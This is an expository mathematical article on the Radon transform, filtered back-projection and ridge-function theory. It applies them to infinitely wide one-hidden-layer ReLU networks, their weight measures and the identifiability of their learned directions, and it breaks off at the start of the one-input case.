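# The Radon transform and infinitely wide neural networks: ridge functions, inversion and the identifiability of learned features

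## Ridge functions, infinitely wide networks and the Radon transform

A neural network with one hidden layer turns a vector x of d numbers into a single number by way of k intermediate units, the neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector w_i and an offset b_i. It forms the number w_i·x − b_i and feeds it through a fixed function σ of one variable, the activation. The network multiplies the results by output weights a_i and adds them up, together with a constant c:

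f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x − b_1) + … + a_k σ(w_k·x − b_k) + c

The standard activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for which σ(t) = max(0, t).

The Radon transform takes a function on d-dimensional space to its integrals over all hyperplanes, which are lines when d = 2 and planes when d = 3. Johann Radon proved in 1917 that these integrals determine the function, and Fritz John later gave recovery formulas for every dimension, as Helgason (1964) recounts in *A Duality in Integral Geometry; Some Generalizations of the Radon Transform*. The best-known use is in medical imaging, which Helgason describes in *Radon Transform*. A thin X-ray beam loses intensity as it crosses the body, and the logarithm of the ratio of its initial to final intensity equals the integral of the density along the beam. A scanner therefore measures line integrals, and a computer reconstructs the image from them.

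A neuron's output depends on x only through w·x, so it is constant on every hyperplane perpendicular to w, and the Radon transform integrates a function over hyperplanes. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) reports that Carroll and Dickinson in 1989 and Ito in 1991 used the transform to construct approximating networks, when the main concern was how many threshold or sigmoid units an approximation needs. More recent work instead uses the transform to try to recover the weights from a given function.

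### From a sum of neurons to a weight measure

*Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform* (Unser, 2023) defines a ridge function as a function of the form r(w·x), where r is a one-variable profile and w is a nonzero vector. Over the plane, its graph looks like corrugated sheet metal, with a height that changes along w and stays constant perpendicular to w. Each neuron is a ridge function whose profile is the activation shifted by the bias b. The graph of a ReLU neuron has a single crease along the hyperplane w·x = b, and is flat on one side and rises at a constant rate on the other.

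With ReLU, we can take w to be a unit vector. Since max(0, ct) = c·max(0, t) for positive c, dividing w and b by the length of w and multiplying the output weight by that length leaves the function unchanged. A neuron is then a pair (w, b) with an output weight, and the possible pairs form the unit sphere times the real line. For d = 2 the sphere is a circle and the set of pairs is an ordinary infinite cylinder, so people call it a cylinder in higher dimensions too.

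Now put a point mass of size a_i at each (w_i, b_i) on the cylinder. These masses make up a signed measure α, the weight measure, and the sum over neurons becomes an integral:

f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x − b) dα(w, b) + c

The integral also allows α to have a density α(w, b) instead of consisting of finitely many points. Then α(w, b) dw db is the total output weight of the neurons with direction near w and offset near b, and the network is called an infinite-width network. For ReLU, a neuron with a very negative offset has a very large output everywhere near the origin, so the integral can diverge even if α has finite mass. Ongie and colleagues therefore replace σ(w·x − b) by σ(w·x − b) − σ(−b). This difference is at most |x| in absolute value, so the integral converges whenever α has finite mass. For a finite network, the replacement only changes the constant c.

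The size of a weight measure is its total variation. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, defines it as the largest value of ∫ g dα over continuous functions g with values between −1 and 1. For a measure with density α(w, b), it is the integral of |α(w, b)|, and for a finite network with distinct neurons it is the sum |a_1| + … + |a_k|. A hundred neurons with output weight 0.01 have the same total variation as one neuron with output weight 1, so total variation is not a measure of how many neurons there are.

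A common training penalty is half the sum of the squares of all the weights, excluding offsets. For a single ReLU neuron with unnormalised w and output weight a, this is ½(|w|² + a²), which is at least |a||w| and equals it when the neuron is rescaled so that |w| = |a|. After w is normalised, |a||w| is the size of the output weight. Ongie and colleagues use this argument, taken from earlier work, to show that penalising squared weights amounts to penalising the total variation.

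The weight measure α also removes two trivial ambiguities, since it doesn't change when neurons are reordered or when one neuron is split into two identical copies that divide its output weight between them. Two networks with the same α can be treated as the same network here. The interesting case is when two different measures give the same function.

In another infinite-width limit, the kernel or "lazy" limit, output weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, and training changes the hidden weights so little that their directions stay essentially where random initialisation put them, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. In the limit that leads to a weight measure, output weights shrink like one over the width, so the hidden weights have to move further to compensate, and α can change shape during training.

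### Integrals over hyperplanes, and back again

For a function f that is integrable on d-dimensional space, the Radon transform is

Rf(w, b) = the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = b

with respect to ordinary (d−1)-dimensional area. It is a function on the same cylinder that holds the weight measure.

Each hyperplane corresponds to two points on the cylinder, (w, b) and (−w, −b), because the equations w·x = b and (−w)·x = −b have the same solutions. A function or measure on the cylinder is even if it is unchanged when these points are swapped, and odd if it changes sign. Any weight measure is the sum of an even part and an odd part. Rf is even, so the duplication causes it no problems, but it matters for networks because the ReLU neurons at (w, b) and (−w, −b) are different functions. They share a crease and rise on opposite sides of it. Subtracting the second from the first cancels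 the crease and leaves the affine function w·x − b.

The companion of the Radon transform is back-projection, R∗. It takes a function φ on the cylinder and returns a function of x:

R∗φ(x) = ∫ φ(w, w·x) dw

Here dw is surface area on the unit sphere. For a given direction w, the hyperplane through x has offset w·x, so the formula integrates φ over all hyperplanes through x. The lecture notes *Analysis and X-ray tomography* (2017) describe the analogous pair for lines as a duality, in which one map integrates over the points on a line and the other over the lines through a point. R∗ is the adjoint of R, meaning that ∫∫ Rf(w, b) φ(w, b) db dw = ∫ f(x) R∗φ(x) dx. For fixed w, the hyperplanes w·x = b fill the whole space as b varies, so the inner integral on the left is ∫ f(x) φ(w, w·x) dx. Integrating this over w gives the right side.

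If φ is odd, the contributions of w and −w to R∗φ(x) cancel, so R∗φ is zero everywhere. Back-projection therefore loses the odd part of its input.

An infinite-width network is itself a back-projection, as Unser points out. Suppose α has a density, and do the integral over offsets first. All the neurons with direction w add up to one ridge function with profile

p_w(t) = ∫ σ(t − b) α(w, b) db

and the network is f(x) = ∫ p_w(w·x) dw, up to the constant. In other words, smear α along the offset axis with the activation, then back-project. Anyone who wants α from f has to undo these two steps in reverse order. Undoing the smearing is a one-variable problem, and for ReLU it comes down to differentiating twice, which leads to an explicit density of ReLU weights. For other activations the usual tool is the ridgelet transform, which *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional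 Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (2026) describes as the continuous counterpart of a depth-two network. Undoing the back-projection is where the classical theory comes in.

### The Fourier slice theorem and filtered back-projection

The same stacking of hyperplanes gives an identity that Unser calls the ridge identity. For a bounded profile r and an integrable f,

∫ f(x) r(w·x) dx = ∫ Rf(w, b) r(b) db

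The left side is the correlation of f with a ridge function in direction w. The right side depends on f only through its Radon transform in that direction, so two functions with the same Rf(w, ·) correlate equally with every ridge function in direction w.

Take r(t) = exp(−iωt). The left side becomes the d-dimensional Fourier transform of f at the frequency ωw, with the convention f̂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) exp(−iξ·x) dx. The right side is the one-dimensional Fourier transform of Rf(w, ·) in the offset, at frequency ω. Hence

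(Fourier transform in b of Rf)(w, ω) = f̂(ωw)

By the Fourier slice theorem, the integrals of f over all hyperplanes with normal direction w determine f̂ along the line through the origin in direction w, and are determined by it. As w ranges over all directions, these lines cover the whole frequency space. If every hyperplane integral of an integrable f is zero, then f̂ is zero and so is f.

Uniqueness is settled at this point, and a formula takes only a few more lines. He and Tian (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Sandwich and Approximation Rates of Radon-Domain L^p Ridge Integral Spaces*, give a compact derivation that runs roughly as follows. Start from the ordinary Fourier inversion formula, f(x) = (2π)^(−d) ∫ f̂(ξ) exp(iξ·x) dξ, and write ξ = ωw in polar coordinates, which brings in a factor |ω|^(d−1). If ω runs over the whole real line and w over the whole sphere, every frequency turns up twice,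 once as ωw and once as (−ω)(−w), so divide by two:

f(x) = ½ (2π)^(−d) ∫ ∫ |ω|^(d−1) f̂(ωw) exp(iω w·x) dω dw

By the slice theorem f̂(ωw) is the Fourier transform of Rf in the offset. The inner integral is then 2π times a filtered version of Rf, the one obtained by multiplying its offset frequencies by |ω|^(d−1), at the offset w·x. Write Λ^(d−1) for this filter. The outer integral is a back-projection, so

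f = γ_d R∗ Λ^(d−1) R f, with γ_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1))

The filter can also come last. The Laplacian Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in the d coordinates, and −Δ multiplies the wave exp(iω w·x) by ω². Its power (−Δ)^((d−1)/2) multiplies the wave by |ω|^(d−1), which is exactly what Λ^(d−1) did before the back-projection. This gives the form

f = γ_d (−Δ)^((d−1)/2) R∗R f

Both versions go by the name of filtered back-projection. The constant is 1/(4π) in the plane and 1/(8π²) in three dimensions. Even d = 1 works: a hyperplane is then a single point, there are two directions, R∗Rf is 2f, and γ_1 = ½ removes the double counting. (Constants differ between books. Helgason averages over the sphere where the definition above integrates, and has 1/(2π) for the three-dimensional constant, which agrees once one divides by the sphere's area, 4π.)

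Inversion needs a filter because back-projecting Rf without one gives a blurred copy of f. In the normalisation above, R∗Rf(x) is a constant times ∫ f(y)/|x − y| dy, so every point y contributes to the value at x with a weight that falls off only as one over the distance. In three dimensions the constant is 2π and the integral is the electrostatic potential of a charge distribution f. When d = 3, the inversion formula simply applies the Laplacian, which recovers the charges from their potential.

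The first version of the formula expresses f as a continuous sum of ridge functions, one for each direction w, because the filtered transform for a fixed w is a function of w·x alone. The profile for direction w is γ_d Λ^(d−1) Rf(w, ·). Helgason calls this a decomposition into plane waves and is interested in its use in partial differential equations, where it can reduce a problem in n variables to a problem in one. The decomposition also shows that a smooth, rapidly decaying function has at least one representation by ridge functions.

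The inversion formula requires sufficient decay. Helgason's book cites a 1982 example by Zalcman of a nonzero smooth function on the plane that decays like 1/|x|² along each line and has integral zero over every line. A single ReLU neuron grows without bound, and its integral over most hyperplanes is infinite, so its Radon transform does not exist in the classical sense. Applying the inversion formula to ReLU networks therefore requires a workaround, usually differentiating first or working with generalised functions.

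### Local in odd dimensions, non-local in even ones

Whether d is odd or even determines how much of Rf one needs to find f at a single point.

If d is odd, then d − 1 is even and |ω|^(d−1) equals the polynomial ω^(d−1). Multiplying a Fourier transform by a polynomial corresponds to taking derivatives, so (−Δ)^((d−1)/2) is, up to sign, the ordinary Laplacian applied (d−1)/2 times. A derivative at x depends only on values near x, and R∗Rf near x depends only on the integrals of f over hyperplanes that pass near x. In three dimensions, then, the integrals over planes that meet a small ball are enough to recover f inside the ball.

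If d is even, |ω|^(d−1) equals ω^(d−1) times the sign of ω, and the sign has a jump at zero that no polynomial can imitate. Multiplying frequencies by the sign corresponds, up to a constant factor, to the Hilbert transform, an integral over the entire offset axis with weight 1/(t − b). In the plane the recovered value f(x) is a constant times

∫ ∫ ∂_b Rf(w, b) / (w·x − b) db dw

where the inner integral is a principal value (leave out a small symmetric gap around b = w·x and let it shrink). Lines far from x count less than lines close to it, but in general none of them drops out. *Exact reconstruction formulas for a Radon transform over cones* (2013) finds the same split for integrals over cones: in even dimensions its formulas need the integrals over all the cones to recover one value.

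The failure in even dimensions is only partial. According to *Analysis and X-ray tomography*, the integrals over the lines that meet a small region determine the jumps and other singularities of f in that region, though not f itself. A ReLU network with finitely many neurons is affine except at its creases, so these singularities are what one would most want to find.

### A Gaussian in three dimensions

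The whole procedure fits on half a page for f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) with d = 3.

Take a plane with offset b. A point on it satisfies |x|² = b² + |y|², where y is its position within the plane relative to the point nearest the origin. The factor exp(−b²/2) comes out of the integral, and the integral of exp(−|y|²/2) over a plane is 2π. So

Rf(w, b) = 2π exp(−b²/2)

for every direction w. The slice theorem is easy to confirm here. The one-dimensional Fourier transform of this function is (2π)^(3/2) exp(−ω²/2), which is the three-dimensional Fourier transform of f at distance |ω| from the origin.

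Next, back-project. Let r = |x| and let u be the cosine of the angle between w and x, so that w·x = ru. On the unit sphere in three dimensions the area between u and u + du is 2π du, whatever u is. Hence

R∗Rf(x) = 2π · 2π ∫ exp(−r²u²/2) du, with u from −1 to 1

Substituting s = ru and using the symmetry of the integrand turns this into 8π² E(r)/r, where E(r) is the integral of exp(−s²/2) from 0 to r. At the origin the value is 8π², about 79. For large r, E(r) levels off near 1.25, so the function decays only like 1/r. At r = 3 the original Gaussian has dropped to about 1% of its central value, while the unfiltered back-projection is still at about 42% of its own.

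Now apply the filter. For a function of the form g(r)/r in three dimensions, the Laplacian is g″(r)/r. Here g = 8π² E, and E′(r) = exp(−r²/2), so E″(r) = −r exp(−r²/2). Therefore

Δ(8π² E(r)/r) = −8π² exp(−r²/2)

and multiplying by −1/(8π²) returns f exactly.

The other order makes a good check, and it shows the ridge functions themselves. *An iterative inversion of weighted Radon transforms along hyperplanes* (2016) states the three-dimensional formula with the filter first: differentiate Rf twice in the offset, integrate over the sphere, multiply by −1/(8π²). The second derivative of 2π exp(−b²/2) is 2π(b² − 1) exp(−b²/2), so each direction contributes a ridge function with profile

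p(t) = (1 − t²) exp(−t²/2) / (4π)

Integrating p(w·x) over the sphere as before gives the integral of (1 − r²u²) exp(−r²u²/2) over u from 0 to 1. The integrand is the derivative of u·exp(−r²u²/2), so the integral equals exp(−r²/2), the original Gaussian. The profile p is positive for |t| < 1 and negative for |t| > 1, and its negative parts remove the long 1/r tail that plain back-projection leaves. Representing a bump that is positive everywhere and has no preferred direction therefore still requires ridge functions that take negative values, and it requires them in every direction.

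### Which weights made this function?

The Gaussian calculation found one set of ridge functions that adds up to f, but there are many others. Adding any odd function on the cylinder to the profiles leaves the sum unchanged, because R∗ sends odd functions to zero. Unser stresses that the null space of R∗ (everything it sends to zero) is larger still if one allows distributions on the cylinder, since it then contains many even ones as well. For example, one can add a constant c(w) to the profile in each direction w, where c is even and integrates to zero over the sphere. Each added ridge function is constant, and together they cancel. Whether an actual network can produce such a cancellation depends on the activation and on the requirement that α have finite total variation. A constant profile extends over the whole offset axis, and a finite amount of ReLU weight may or may not be able to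 produce it.

Inversion can fail to fully recover even a single neuron. He and Tian apply a filtered inversion operator, with extra offset derivatives to undo the activation, to one ReLU neuron at (w, b) with output weight 1. This gives two point masses of size ½, one at (w, b) and one at (−w, −b). The corresponding neurons have the same crease as the original, but they add up to ½|w·x − b|, which differs from the original neuron by the affine function ½(w·x − b). The inversion therefore loses which side of the crease the neuron was active on, and if the model allows arbitrary affine terms, the function doesn't determine that side.

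One can also look for the weight measure with the least total variation, hoping that it is unique. Dus (2026), in *Radon Measure Representations for Infinite-Width Neural Networks with Singular Activations*, notes that such minimisers need not be unique in the classical setting. For ReLU and several other activations, he gives a closed formula for a canonical choice, but only among measures whose distribution of weight over directions has a density. This excludes every nonzero finite network, because its weight is concentrated on finitely many directions.

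The problem is to determine which weight measures produce a given function and how much those measures have in common. The directions in α are the features that a one-hidden-layer network uses. If the function determines α up to a short list of harmless changes, such as the affine term above, then the features are identifiable and can be attributed to the function itself. If very different measures give the same function, a list of features describes only one particular network, because another network with identical outputs could have different features.

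## Sums of ridge functions with few directions

A one-hidden-layer network with n distinct directions is a sum

f(x) = g_1(w_1·x) + … + g_n(w_n·x)

where the profile g_i collects all the neurons whose weight vectors are parallel to w_i. A given activation can produce only some profiles. The classical theory drops that restriction and lets each g_i be any function of one variable, while n stays finite. (The w_i need not have length 1 here, because g_i can absorb a factor.) Free profiles give more ways of writing the same f. So if f determines a direction in this setting, it also determines that direction when the activation is fixed.

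### Reconstructing an image from n views

Logan and Shepp coined the term "ridge function" in *Optimal Reconstruction of a Function from Its Projections* (1975), while working on a problem about scanners. Pinkus remarks in *Ridge Functions* (2015) that Logan and Shepp seem not to have known the older name, "plane waves".

A real scanner covers only finitely many directions. Let f be a square-integrable function on the unit disc, and suppose we know Rf(w_i, b) for n directions w_i and every offset b. Many functions have the same n projections. Logan and Shepp pick the one with the smallest mean square, which also varies least about its average. They show that this function is a sum of n ridge functions, one in each measured direction, and that it is the best mean-square approximation to f among all such sums.

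To see why, let s be the best approximation to f by sums of ridge functions in the n directions. The error f − s is orthogonal to every ridge function in each direction w_i, so by the ridge identity R(f − s)(w_i, ·) integrates to zero against every profile g and must be zero. Hence s has the same projections as f. If h is any other function with those projections, then h − s has zero projections and is therefore orthogonal to s, so ‖h‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖h − s‖² > ‖s‖².

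For equally spaced directions Logan and Shepp solve for the profiles explicitly. Put b = cos τ and expand the data in sines, so that Rf(w_i, cos τ) is the sum of c_i(k) sin kτ over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Up to k = n, one can take g_i(cos τ) sin τ to have the coefficients

(k/2n) c_i(k)

The factor k plays the same role as the filter |ω| in the planar inversion formula. For k > n, the coefficients mix the views and the formula gets complicated. If we drop these terms, each profile becomes a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, and the sum is the best polynomial approximation to f on the disc of degree at most n − 1. We can check this with f = 1. The chord at offset cos τ has length 2 sin τ, so c_i(1) = 2, each profile is the constant 1/n, and the n profiles add up to 1.

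### Which directions are enough

The best approximation can still be poor, and the density theorem describes when more ridge functions would help. Let A be a finite or infinite set of directions. Finite sums of continuous ridge functions with directions in A can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every bounded region, as closely as desired, exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial (one whose terms all have the same degree) vanishes on all of A. Vostretsov and Kreines proved this in 1961. Lin and Pinkus extended it in *Fundamentality of ridge functions* (1993) to functions that depend on several linear combinations of the coordinates.

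Most of the proof is one derivative rule. Let q be a homogeneous polynomial of degree m, and let q(D) be the differential operator that results from replacing each variable x_k by ∂/∂x_k. Each derivative of g(w·x) brings out a factor w_k, so

q(D) g(w·x) = q(w) g^(m)(w·x)

Suppose some nonzero homogeneous polynomial q vanishes on A. Then every sum of smooth ridge functions with directions in A solves the equation q(D)f = 0. Sums with continuous profiles, and uniform limits of such sums, solve it in the weak sense. But q itself does not solve it, because q(D)q is a sum of squared coefficients times positive factorials, which is positive, so the sums are not dense.

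Now suppose no nonzero homogeneous polynomial vanishes on A. If the powers (w·x)^m with w in A did not span the homogeneous polynomials of degree m, some nonzero linear functional on those polynomials would vanish on all the powers. Every such functional has the form p ↦ q(D)p for some nonzero homogeneous polynomial q of degree m, and q(D)(w·x)^m = m! q(w) by the derivative rule. So q would vanish on A, contrary to assumption. The sums therefore contain every polynomial, so they are dense by Weierstrass's theorem.

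Sums of ridge functions with finitely many fixed directions w_1, …, w_n cannot approximate every continuous function when d is at least 2. If each c_i is a nonzero vector perpendicular to w_i, the product (c_1·x)(c_2·x)…(c_n·x) is a nonzero homogeneous polynomial that vanishes at every w_i. With the two coordinate axes in the plane, the sums are f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), and they satisfy ∂²f/∂x∂y = 0. The quantity f(0,0) + f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) is 0 for every such sum and 1 for the function xy. So every such sum differs from xy by at least ¼ somewhere on the unit square, and x/2 + y/2 − ¼ never differs from it by more than ¼ there. A sum along the two diagonal directions equals xy exactly, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

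According to *Approximating By Ridge Functions* (Pinkus, 1997), a function f on the plane is a sum of ridge functions in the given directions if and only if it solves the differential equation in the weak sense. In three or more dimensions, no single equation is both necessary and sufficient.

The same polynomial q can be used to construct images that Logan and Shepp's scanner cannot detect. Let φ be a smooth bump that vanishes near the edge of the disc. The Radon transform of q(D)φ in direction w is q(w) times the m-th derivative of Rφ(w, ·), so it is zero in every measured direction, because q vanishes there. We can therefore add any multiple of q(D)φ to the image without changing the data.

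In the plane, any infinite set of directions is enough, provided no two are parallel, because a nonzero homogeneous polynomial of degree m in two variables vanishes on at most m lines through the origin. In three dimensions, an infinite set may not be enough. For example, the polynomial z vanishes on all horizontal directions, and ridge functions in those directions don't depend on z. Ismailov (2020) points out in *Notes on Ridge Functions and Neural Networks* that a small open patch of the sphere is enough in any dimension.

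When only a few directions are allowed, it makes sense to fit them to f. Statisticians call this projection pursuit, and Pinkus describes a 1981 algorithm by Friedman and Stuetzle that subtracts one ridge function at a time. For a fixed w, the best profile at offset b is the average of the current remainder over the hyperplane w·x = b, which is a Radon transform divided by the mass of the hyperplane. Subtracting the ridge function with this profile reduces the squared error by the function's squared norm, so the algorithm looks for the w that makes this norm largest. The remainder tends to zero, but the search over w is hard, and the first n steps need not give the best sum of n ridge functions.

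### When a sum of ridge functions is zero

Suppose f has two different representations as a finite sum of ridge functions. Subtract one from the other and merge any parallel directions, and you get a sum of ridge functions that is zero everywhere. Buhmann and Pinkus (1999), in *Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions*, prove that this can happen only in a very restricted way. If n ≥ 2, no two of w_1, …, w_n are parallel, the profiles are continuous, and

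g_1(w_1·x) + … + g_n(w_n·x) = 0 for all x,

then every g_i is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2.

The proof removes one term at a time. Work in the plane and assume for now that the profiles have n − 1 continuous derivatives. For w_j = (a_j, b_j), let c_j = (−b_j, a_j), which is perpendicular to w_j. The derivative of g(w·x) in the direction c is (c·w) g′(w·x). Differentiating the sum in the direction c_j therefore removes the j-th term and replaces every other profile with a nonzero multiple of its derivative. After we do this for every j other than a chosen index r, only a nonzero constant times the (n−1)-th derivative of g_r remains. This must be zero, so g_r is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2. In higher dimensions the proof is the same, with c_j chosen perpendicular to w_j but not to w_r.

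When the profiles are only continuous, Buhmann and Pinkus average the identity over small shifts of x, which smooths all the profiles at once. The smoothed profiles are polynomials of degree at most n − 2, and they converge to the original ones as the shifts shrink. A version of this argument works for locally integrable profiles, but some regularity is necessary. There are discontinuous functions h with h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y) for all x and y, and they make h(x) + h(y) − h(x + y) a vanishing sum of three ridge functions that aren't polynomials.

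An example with n = 4 is

(x + y)² + (x − y)² − 2x² − 2y² = 0

The directions are (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the profiles have degree 2, the highest that the theorem permits. To see the proof at work, start from arbitrary smooth profiles with

g_1(x + y) + g_2(x − y) + g_3(x) + g_4(y) = 0

Differentiating in x removes g_4 and leaves g_1′(x + y) + g_2′(x − y) + g_3′(x) = 0. Differentiating in y then removes g_3 and leaves g_1″(x + y) − g_2″(x − y) = 0. Since x − y is constant along the direction (1, 1), applying ∂/∂x + ∂/∂y removes g_2 and leaves 2g_1‴(x + y) = 0, so g_1 is at most quadratic. By the second equation, g_1 and g_2 have the same quadratic coefficient, and expanding the squares shows that g_3 and g_4 each have −2 times that coefficient. The example is therefore the only purely quadratic relation between these four directions, up to a common factor.

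Since (x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2x² + 2y², we can describe this function as having either two diagonal features or two features along the axes. Both descriptions are correct, because the function is twice the squared distance from the origin and has no preferred direction.

Now replace the squares on the left by absolute values, so that f = |x + y| + |x − y|. The absolute value is not a polynomial, so by the theorem nothing in other directions can cancel it. Every finite sum of continuous ridge functions that equals f must contain both diagonal directions. The same goes for any f: a direction whose profile is not a polynomial appears in every finite representation, and its profile is the same in all of them up to adding a polynomial. The degree of that polynomial is at most N − 2, where N is the number of distinct directions in the two representations together. (With a fixed activation, what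 remains is to find out when shifted and scaled copies of it in one direction add up to a polynomial.)

Logan and Shepp had already found the same limit on the disc. Their equations for the profiles have a single solution for each frequency k ≥ n and many solutions for k < n. Since frequency k corresponds to a polynomial of degree k − 1, the undetermined part of the profiles consists of polynomials of degree at most n − 2.

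This bound can't be improved in the plane, but it often can in higher dimensions. For example, if g_1(x) + g_2(y) + g_3(z) = 0, the theorem allows linear profiles, but differentiating once in each variable shows that all three profiles are constant.

Buhmann and Pinkus show that if f has k ≥ n − 1 continuous derivatives and its profiles are locally integrable, then each profile also has k continuous derivatives, so rough profiles cannot add up to such an f. If the profiles are arbitrary, *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) shows that a smooth f can still be written as a sum of ridge functions with smooth profiles plus a polynomial in x, and that the polynomial is not needed when the directions have rational coordinates.

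### Finding the directions, and how stable they are

If we know f and the directions, the n − 1 differentiations in the proof give us the (n−1)-th derivative of each profile. Buhmann and Pinkus also show how to find unknown directions. For a single ridge function, the ratio of two partial derivatives of f equals the ratio of the corresponding coordinates of w. For a sum of n ridge functions, they use derivatives of order 2n − 1 at the origin.

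We can recover the directions in f(x, y) = exp(x + 2y) + exp(x − y) from its third derivatives at the origin, knowing otherwise only that n = 2. These derivatives, in order from ∂³f/∂x³ to ∂³f/∂y³, are 2, 1, 5 and 7. If the directions are (1, δ_1) and (1, δ_2), these numbers must equal C_1δ_1^k + C_2δ_2^k for k = 0, 1, 2, 3. Any such sequence satisfies a recurrence in which each number is p times the previous one plus q times the one before that. Solving 5 = p + 2q and 7 = 5p + q gives p = 1 and q = 2, so δ_1 and δ_2 are the roots of δ² = δ + 2, which are 2 and −1. The directions are therefore (1, 2) and (1, −1), which match the exponents in f.

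Buhmann and Pinkus call their method more theoretical than practical. It requires every profile to have a nonzero derivative of order 2n − 1 at zero, and ReLU profiles never meet this condition because they are piecewise linear.

Small errors in f are a more general problem. Donoho, in *Ridge Functions and Orthonormal Ridgelets*, repeats a criticism by Candès that a slight change in f can greatly change the directions, offsets and coefficients of an approximation by N ridge functions, which are therefore "not interpretable as having any reliable meaning". Both turned to ridgelets instead. For example, one function could be the average of |w·x| over 20 unit vectors w spaced 9 degrees apart in a half-circle, and another the same average after all the vectors are rotated by 4.5 degrees. On the unit disc both functions reach about 0.64, and they never differ by more than 0.002. They have no direction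 in common, even though by the uniqueness theorem each function on the whole plane determines its own 20 directions. Anyone who knows f only to within one percent on the disc can't tell which set of directions is right.

### The first networks built by inversion

In *Construction of Neural Nets Using the Radon Transform*, Carroll and Dickinson (1989) used the inversion formula to choose a network's weights without training. Their activation is a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from one constant level to another. To approximate a target f on a cube, they treat the network as a back-projection over finitely many directions.

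1. Smooth f slightly, so that its Radon transform is smooth too.
2. Cut half of the unit sphere into k^(d−1) cells and pick one direction w_i in each. Half is enough, since Rf is even.
3. Compute Rf(w_i, ·) and filter it in the offset, as in filtered back-projection. The result is a profile h_i.
4. Approximate each h_i by a staircase, and each step of the staircase by a steep sigmoid.
5. Multiply by the area of the cell and add everything up.

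The neurons then form blocks, one for each direction w_i, and all the neurons in a block share that direction. Their output weights are the heights of the steps times the area of the cell. Carroll and Dickinson separately bound the error from using finitely many directions and the error from the sigmoids. They prove that the total mean-square error can be made arbitrarily small for any square-integrable f that vanishes outside a bounded set.

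They try it on a continuous version of three-bit parity, with a Gaussian peak of height 1 or −1 at each corner of a cube. With k = 3 there are nine directions. Symmetry makes the profile zero in five of them, and the other four share one profile up to sign. Three sigmoids fit that profile well, so the network has 12 neurons. Its mean-square error is about 0.013, a tenth of the mean square of the target, and its output has the correct sign in every octant. Replacing the sigmoids with the exact profiles lowers the error only to 0.011, so nearly all of the error comes from using so few directions.

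Carroll and Dickinson know that any finite set of directions misses some functions, however large. They cite Helgason for the claim that any infinite set of directions is enough to determine a function that vanishes outside a bounded set. This is true in the plane but false in three dimensions, where the z-derivative of a bump function integrates to zero over each of the infinitely many vertical planes. The error does not affect their argument, because their grid of directions becomes dense in the sphere as k grows.

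Ito (1991), in *Representation of Functions by Superpositions of a Step or Sigmoid Function*, first obtains an exact formula with infinitely many neurons and only then makes it finite. Let H be the step function, 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. A smooth profile p that vanishes at −∞ is a sum of infinitely many small steps, p(t) = ∫ H(t − b) p′(b) db. Applying this to the filtered profile in each direction gives

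f(x) = ∫ ∫ H(w·x − b) α(w, b) db dw

where α is the derivative in b of the filtered Radon transform. For the three-dimensional Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), the profile was (1 − t²) exp(−t²/2)/(4π), so the weight density is

α(w, b) = (b³ − 3b) exp(−b²/2) / (4π)

which agrees with Ito's own calculation. Its total variation is about 3.8. The density is odd on the cylinder. The step neurons at (w, b) and (−w, −b) add up to the constant 1, so neurons with opposite weights on the same hyperplane reinforce each other up to a constant.

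Ito then approximates the integral by a finite sum, uniformly on all of space, for any continuous f that decays rapidly. Step functions don't decay, so small errors could add up far from the origin. To control them, he divides the cylinder into small cells and replaces the neurons in each cell by one neuron that carries their total weight. If no hyperplane in a cell passes through x, the cell's neurons are all on or all off at x, so the replacement changes nothing there. The error at x therefore comes only from cells with a hyperplane through x, and he can make the cells small enough that, for every x at once, these carry very little weight.

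In both constructions the directions form a grid that is independent of f, and f affects only the output weights. If we apply Carroll and Dickinson's method to a single sigmoid neuron cut off outside a cube, it returns neurons in nearly every direction of the grid, because the network must also reproduce the edges of the cube.

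## Reading the weights of a ReLU network from its function

Carroll and Dickinson's construction and Ito's formula each produce one set of weights for a function f. Many other sets represent f equally well, and neither method ranks them. A training penalty ranks them by favouring small weights. For ReLU networks, Radon inversion gives one of the sets with the lowest penalty, apart from a linear term, so we can compute it from f without training.

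### From squared weights to total variation

The squared-weight penalty of a ReLU neuron is at least |a||w| by the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, and it reaches this minimum when we rescale the neuron so that |w| = |a|. For example, a neuron with |w| = 4 and a = 1 has a penalty of 8.5. Halving w and doubling a reduces the penalty to its minimum of 4.

This is why minimising the squared weights over all networks that compute f is equivalent to minimising total variation. The equivalence requires the penalty to exclude the offsets. If it included b², a neuron with unit w would add |a|√(1 + b²) to the penalty, so neurons with distant creases would be penalised heavily.

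The match with total variation is also special to ReLU. *Integral representations of shallow neural network with Rectified Power Unit activation function* (Abdeljawad and Grohs, 2021) studies the activations max(0, t)^p and changes the penalty to ½(|w|² + |a|^(2/p)) so that the same argument applies. A neuron with unit w then contributes |a|^(1/p) to the penalty. With p = 2, splitting a neuron of weight 1 into two equal copies raises the total penalty from 1 to about 1.41, whereas with ReLU it leaves the penalty unchanged.

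No finite ReLU network equals a Gaussian exactly, so the Gaussian's cost must be defined as a limit. For each small ε, Ongie and colleagues take the lowest cost of any finite network that stays within ε of f on the ball of radius 1/ε and agrees with f at the origin, then let ε go to zero. They prove that this limit equals the smallest total variation of any weight measure that produces f exactly.

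### One input

With a single input, the only directions are +1 and −1. Savarese and colleagues (2019) solved this case in *How Do Infinite Width Bounded Norm Networks Look in Function Space?* As Ongie and colleagues report the result, the cost of f is the larger of

∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|

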